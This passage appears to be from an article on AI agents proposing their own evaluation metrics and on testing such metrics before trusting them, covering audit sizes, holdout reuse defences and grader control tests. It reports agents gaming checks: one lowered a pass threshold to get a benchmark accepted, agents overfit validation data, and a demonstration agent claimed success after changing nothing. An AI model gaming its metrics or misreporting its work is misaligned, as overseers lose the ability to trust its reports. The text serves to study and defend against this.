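Without human direction, the benchmark was so easy that it barely separated good systems from better ones. A detailed plan made it harder on both subjects. People could also help partway through. In a third benchmark, about finding hidden bugs in training code, the agent had made little progress after five rounds. Three instructions from a person about how to build the tasks lowered Muse Spark's score to 64.2, compared with 88.1 when the agent continued alone.

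Only one run was done without human direction, and that agent also chose a different subject, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much the people contributed. A harder benchmark also isn't necessarily a better one. The judges guarded against impossible tasks, but they were the same model as the agent that wrote the tasks.

The strongest reason to let agents propose metrics is that research now moves faster than people can write metrics for it. Scientific American reports that the AI Scientist produced a passable paper within 15 hours, for an estimated $140. If each project needs its own metric, checking an agent's proposal should take a person less time than writing a metric. A written proposal also lets people see the choice of metric, whereas an agent with a fixed metric may exploit a flaw that nobody has noticed. Agents can also do much of the detailed work. The AutoBenchmark judges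 spotted answers that had leaked into the task files and a cited source that the agent had never retrieved, neither of which would have been obvious from the scores.

Critics can answer that approval comes too late. The benchmark that Muse Spark designed alone passed all the judges' checks but was still too easy to be very useful. People helped most by deciding what to measure and supplying good sources, which they can't do if they only approve or reject a finished proposal. Omissions from a metric are also harder to notice than errors in it. Someone shown only the language-modelling goal for linear attention might have approved it without thinking of retrieval.

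An agent also has a conflict of interest if it proposes the metric that will later score its own work. AutoBenchmark avoids the most obvious form of this conflict by favouring benchmarks on which models do badly, but most research agents succeed by scoring well.

Timing matters as well. Suppose a change to a model has no real effect, and each possible metric has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If an agent can check ten independent metrics before proposing one, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is

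1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If an agent tries 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The person approving the proposal would see one sensible metric and a positive result. Real metrics overlap, so the true risk would be lower, but nobody could work it out without knowing how many metrics the agent had tried. Agents should therefore have to propose a metric before they see any results, and someone other than the proposer should keep the record of what the agents ran.

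If people set the aim and choose the sources, an agent can reasonably draft the tasks and grading criteria for someone else to approve. Li and colleagues would leave the aim and sources to people for now. They describe deciding which problems are worth making difficult as "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

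## What tests should a self-generated metric pass before it is trusted?

Before people approve a machine-proposed metric, they need evidence that it works. Its score on the examples used to find it is weak evidence, because a search that tries enough candidates will often find one that fits those examples by luck.

### Perfect scores by chance

Suppose a search proposes 100 metrics, each of which gives the right verdict on 70% of outputs, and tries them all on an anchor set of ten labelled examples. The probability that any one metric gets all ten right is

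0.7¹⁰ = 0.028.

If the metrics make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least one of them gets all ten right is

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁰ = 94%.

On average, about three of the 100 candidates will have a perfect record, although none is better than the rest. Doubling the anchor set to 20 examples cuts the probability of at least one perfect record to 8%, but it rises to 55% if the search tries 1,000 candidates. In a real search, many candidates are small edits of earlier ones, so there are fewer independent chances of a perfect record by luck. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that a search uses the examples a candidate got wrong to fit later candidates to them.

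An audit on 100 held-out outputs, each judged by a human, would expose the problem. The metric with the perfect record would get about 70 right, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 78%, which is enough to rule out near-perfect accuracy. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 human verdicts, and 3 points would take about 900.

Audits of this size are much worse at finding rare faults. If a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, had an LLM grade a data-analysis agent's answers to 153 numerical questions. A person confirmed that all 70 answers the LLM passed were correct, but up to about 4% of such passes could still be wrong.

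*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective outputs. A random audit of 100 would contain about two defective outputs, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Auditing 40 outputs of each kind gives a steadier estimate, but the team must look through about 2,000 outputs to find 40 defective ones, then reweight the results to match the real mix.

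### How an audit set wears out

An audit stops being independent of the search once someone acts on its result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the labels in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It correctly labelled more than 63% of the held-out cases but only 50% of new ones.

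*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an even simpler way to fool a public leaderboard. A contestant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 100 random lists and an audit of 100 pass-or-fail verdicts, this vote would score about 70% but be useless on any other output. Revising a candidate metric after every audit during a metric search has a similar effect, even if unintended.

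The simplest defence is to run the audit once. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes an automated search for ways to make agents use fewer tokens. The researchers freeze the candidate before its final test, and if it fails, they reject it and don't use the result to improve it. A team that follows this rule strictly needs new labels for its next attempt.

Another defence is to limit how much each query reveals about the held-out set. Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out set. If the training and held-out scores are close, it returns the training score. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores.

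Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. With k submissions and n test examples, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to

√(k/n),

while the Ladder's worst error grows in proportion to

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

With 5,000 examples, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and the second by about 1.1. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later reduced the worst-case error further by adding randomness.

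Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried a stricter version on AI research agents. The agents learned only whether each new model beat their best so far, and on all eight datasets they did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. For a score between 0 and 1, the guaranteed margin of error is

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)),

where N is the number of possible feedback histories and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 examples, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points, which is useless.

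Most metric searches have closer to 100 labels than to 5,000. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also found that contestants can severely overfit the Ladder itself when the sample is small. A team with a small audit set should therefore use that set only once.

The worst case is uncommon in practice. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real contest with 1,785 valid submissions, and Bertran and colleagues found none when agents saw only scores. But when Bertran's team gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the result at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

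They also found a way to detect this. A fresh agent received the training data and a description of the winning strategy, at most 128 tokens long, and tried to reproduce the result. It fell short at all 38 of those checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64. A team could test a searched metric the same way, by having a second system rebuild it from a short description and the training labels, but this is an extrapolation because the experiment concerned trained models.

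### Control cases with known answers

Some tests need no new human judgments because the right result is known in advance. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) used six simple cases, including a correct answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a refusal. All seven LLM judges passed, but they differed in how well they handled realistic answers. Failing such a test is a good reason to reject a metric, but passing it shows little more than that the judge understood its instructions.

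A metric should always score two identical answers as a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank texts. If an agent crashes and returns nothing, a judge like this could award it a win.

A judge that called every comparison a tie would pass a test made up of identical pairs, so the team must also check that it can tell different answers apart. In a later experiment, Qwen2.5 32B called all 102 identical pairs ties under both neutral and strict instructions. When one answer was better, it picked that answer 82.4% of the time with neutral instructions but only 58.8% with strict ones. In a larger test with a different model, the judge met the researchers' overall standard but agreed with the benchmark on only 58 of 154 instruction-following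 tasks.

Another test is to worsen or rephrase real outputs and see how the score changes, as Ryan and colleagues did for AutoMetrics. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for LLM judges. The software reverses an answer's meaning, paraphrases it, changes its length or layout, and repeats identical requests. Running eight tests on ten answers takes only 80 calls to the judge.

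None of the four judges tested was reliable throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 40% of paraphrased student essays the expected score on a scale of 1 to 6, where a difference of one point counted as a failure. Changes to spacing and indentation generally reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. The tests themselves also needed checking. When a model edited 16 records of agent runs to make them break a rule, people had to correct 14 of the edits.

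Whether a change is harmless depends on what the metric measures. Extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent to read each metric's specification and code and write tests for it. For a toxicity metric, one test adds a belittling sentence with no swear words to a neutral text and checks that the score does not fall.

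Across five kinds of metric, this produced 3.7 times as many valid groups of tests as Dev and colleagues' fixed list. For judges of factual faithfulness, the new tests' ranking of 11 models had a correlation of 0.852 with the ranking from human labels, compared with 0.100 for the fixed list. But language models both wrote and validated the tests, and the researchers compared the rankings with human labels for only one kind of metric.

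Another easy control is to reverse one of the criteria while keeping the answers the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 1,000 health conversations, and the judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be legitimate, since an answer that ignores a topic can fail both a criterion and its opposite. Still, rates this low suggest that the judge often relied on something other than the rubric.

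### Ranking systems of known strength

A metric should also rank a clearly stronger system above a weaker one. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, used this test at Meta, where an AI agent builds coding benchmarks from changes engineers have already made to the company's software. In each task, a model has to make one of those changes. GPT-5.5 then compares the model's patch with the engineers' patch and scores it from 0 to 100, and a threshold determines whether it passes.

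The agent has to revise a benchmark until the results meet two conditions. Every model's pass rate must be at least 5 percentage points higher than that of any model in a lower tier, and all pass rates must lie between 10% and 85%. People assign models to tiers, but they don't have to label individual tasks. One round takes about 480 agent runs.

To test whether these conditions reject bad graders, the researchers broke the grader in five ways and rescored the same patches from four models on about 52 tasks. Five pairs of these models were from different tiers.

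| Grader | Pass rates, strongest and weakest model | Pairs in the right order by average score | Condition that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 73%, 64% | 5 of 5 | See below |
| Compares with the wrong reference patch | 0%, 0% | 0 of 5 | Range and order |
| Reads only the agent's account of its work | 96%, 90% | 5 of 5 | Range |
| Sees no reference patch | 100%, 90% | 5 of 5 | Range |
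| Scores only the patch's length | 65%, 54% | 3 of 5 | Order |
| Passes anything above 10 out of 100 | 100%, 98% | 5 of 5 | Range |

The conditions rejected all five broken graders, but they would also have rejected the real one, because two pairs of models were only one task apart, well short of the 5-point margin. Shahidi and colleagues had therefore set a looser rule before rescoring that let a grader miss the margin if its average scores put at least four pairs in the correct order. The real grader passed under this rule, and the broken ones still failed. A sample of about 50 tasks is evidently too small for the original rule.

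The most worrying grader never looked at any code, yet it ordered every pair correctly, perhaps because stronger models also write more convincing accounts of their work. Its high pass rates were the only sign of a problem, and it would have gone undetected with a threshold of exactly 94 out of 100. Correct ordering is therefore weak evidence that a metric measures the right thing.

Control cases are better at exposing such a grader. On 142 tasks, the real grader passed every patch by the engineers and rejected every patch that only added a comment, came from a different task or consisted of padding. It passed between 8% and 28% of patches with half of the changed files missing. In a separate demonstration, the researchers told an agent to change nothing and then claim success. A grader that read the record of the agent's actions as well as the agent's account rejected every attempt. With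 the account alone, it would have had no evidence against the claim.

Repeated attempts could also produce the right order by luck. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the results of four equivalent sets of runs so that no true order existed, then drew random benchmarks. At most 0.22% of draws met the ordering condition, rising to 1.4% when the search could try five times. This test covers random redraws but not the deliberate repairs the agent makes. To check those repairs, the researchers ran the finished benchmarks on two models that the agent had not tested during construction, and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points. But GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own patches. That bias can't explain a second result, in which Claude Opus 4.7 passed 6.2 percentage points more tasks at high reasoning effort than at low effort.

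Ranking models can't reveal a fault that lowers every model's score equally. Engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged five to be wrong. In all five, the grader had failed a patch for omitting details that were not in the task description.

### Rerunning and replacing the grader

Running the same grader twice on the same outputs measures its random error. On two further benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues found that up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. The ranking of agents hardly moved, because the changes mostly cancelled out over many tasks. Such an error rate matters much more to a developer who needs to know whether one patch is acceptable.

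When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the grader, the agents ranked in the same order but scored about 11.5 points higher. A team that kept its old pass threshold would start accepting worse work. Raising the threshold by 11.5 points would fix this only if every score rose by the same amount, which is rare. It is safer to run both graders on the same labelled outputs and choose the new threshold that passes the same share of bad ones as the old grader did at the old threshold.

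These tests cost only extra calls to a model, plus the labels for recalibration. They can't detect a mistake that both graders make.

### Separating the optimiser from the grader

A system that both proposes a change and grades it can raise its score by grading leniently. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026), Google's guide to improving agents, therefore has a separate service score every change. In the guide's example, a travel assistant sometimes ignored customers who changed plans partway through a conversation. The service's usual judge writes new criteria for each case and averages the results. In one case, it detected that the assistant had ignored a request but still gave the conversation 0.80 because it met the other four criteria.

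The coding agent that was improving the assistant suggested a separate metric for ignored requests. After the agent added three sentences to the assistant's instructions, the share of conversations with an ignored request fell from 21% to 5%, though the sample was only 25 simulated conversations. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because the agent had written the metric that measured its own fix. A person approved the plan beforehand, which reduces the risk, but it would be safer for someone else to write the metric.

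In Benchmark Factory, the agent could satisfy the conditions by changing how it measured the models. In an early run, one model scored 0% because its name was entered incorrectly. The agent mistook this for poor ability, lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60 and got the benchmark accepted. The researchers later withdrew the acceptance. The agent now has to check that the models ran properly before it reads their scores, and it may change the threshold only after trying other repairs. It can't change the grader or the expected order without outside evidence, and a person reviews every acceptance.

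Even an independent grader can be exploited, so a second evaluator of a different kind should score the outputs without influencing the optimiser. Jarmak's advice is to "watch the relationship, not the rising score". If the metric keeps improving while the second evaluator's scores level off or fall, the system is probably exploiting the metric.

The two evaluators should fail for different reasons. In Zheng and Hsu's experiment, people judged 72 of the agent's answers correct. A program that took the last number in the agent's reply recognised 19 of them, and another version, which looked for the most relevant passage, recognised 62. An LLM recognised 70. The program can miss an answer but can't return a number that isn't in the reply. The LLM can handle messy text but might misread it.

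Small samples make divergence hard to detect. Suppose the second evaluator passes 60% of 200 outputs in one round and 55% of 200 new outputs in the next. The margin of error on that 5-point fall is about 10 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 outputs in each round, the margin is about 4 points. Once the team uses the second evaluator to decide which versions to keep, it is also selecting for versions that pass that evaluator, and it needs another independent check.

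### One metric, three decisions

How much of this testing a team needs depends on how it will use the scores. Suppose a search finds a metric for the product descriptions that Shankar and colleagues studied, and people grade 100 new descriptions after the metric is frozen. The figures in this example are invented.

| People's verdict | Metric passes | Metric fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 10 |
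| Bad | 12 | 28 |

The team first wants to report what share of its descriptions are good. The metric passes 62% and people pass 60%. These rates are close because the metric's false passes and false failures almost cancel. Given the sample size, the metric's pass rate could be anywhere from 7 points too low to 11 points too high. That is adequate for a rough internal figure, and the team can use human labels to correct the average if it needs a more accurate one. The team should also run the control cases and record the metric's version.

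Next, the team wants to publish only descriptions that pass. The same audit supports this, since 50 of the 62 descriptions that passed were good (81%, confidence interval 69% to 89%), compared with 60% of all descriptions.

The audit included only one description per product, so picking the best of four descriptions for each product requires new evidence. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when picking the correct run from a group than when comparing it with one alternative. Landesberg recommends reporting how well a judge ranks answers to the same request, how often it gives them equal scores, and how good its choices are.

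The team therefore has people rate four descriptions of each of 50 products from 1 to 5. A random choice averages 3.0, the best description averages 4.0, and the metric's choice averages 3.3. The metric's gain of 0.3 over a random choice exceeds the margin of error of 0.2, so the metric helps, but it achieves only about 30% of the possible improvement. The team could reasonably use it to discard bad descriptions and have a person choose among the rest.

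Finally, the team considers training the writing model on the metric. The team runs a pilot, saves the model at several points, and has people grade 200 descriptions from each version without telling them which version wrote each one.

| Training steps | Metric's pass rate | People's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 60% |
| 100 | 75% | 68% |
| 300 | 88% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 58% |

The pass rate based on people's judgments falls by 12 points between steps 300 and 1,000, more than the 9-point margin of error, while the metric's pass rate keeps rising. The figures for steps 100 and 300 are too close to tell apart. The team should therefore stop by step 300, but it can't assume the same limit will hold for another model or a longer list of products.

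The initial audit took 100 human verdicts, the test of choosing took another 200, and the training pilot took 800. Even these 1,100 verdicts would not rule out a rare flaw that a model might learn to exploit during training. To show with 95% confidence that a flaw affects fewer than one output in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 random outputs and find no example of it. Labelling that many for every metric is rarely practical, so a team that trains a model on a metric has to keep auditing new outputs as the model changes.
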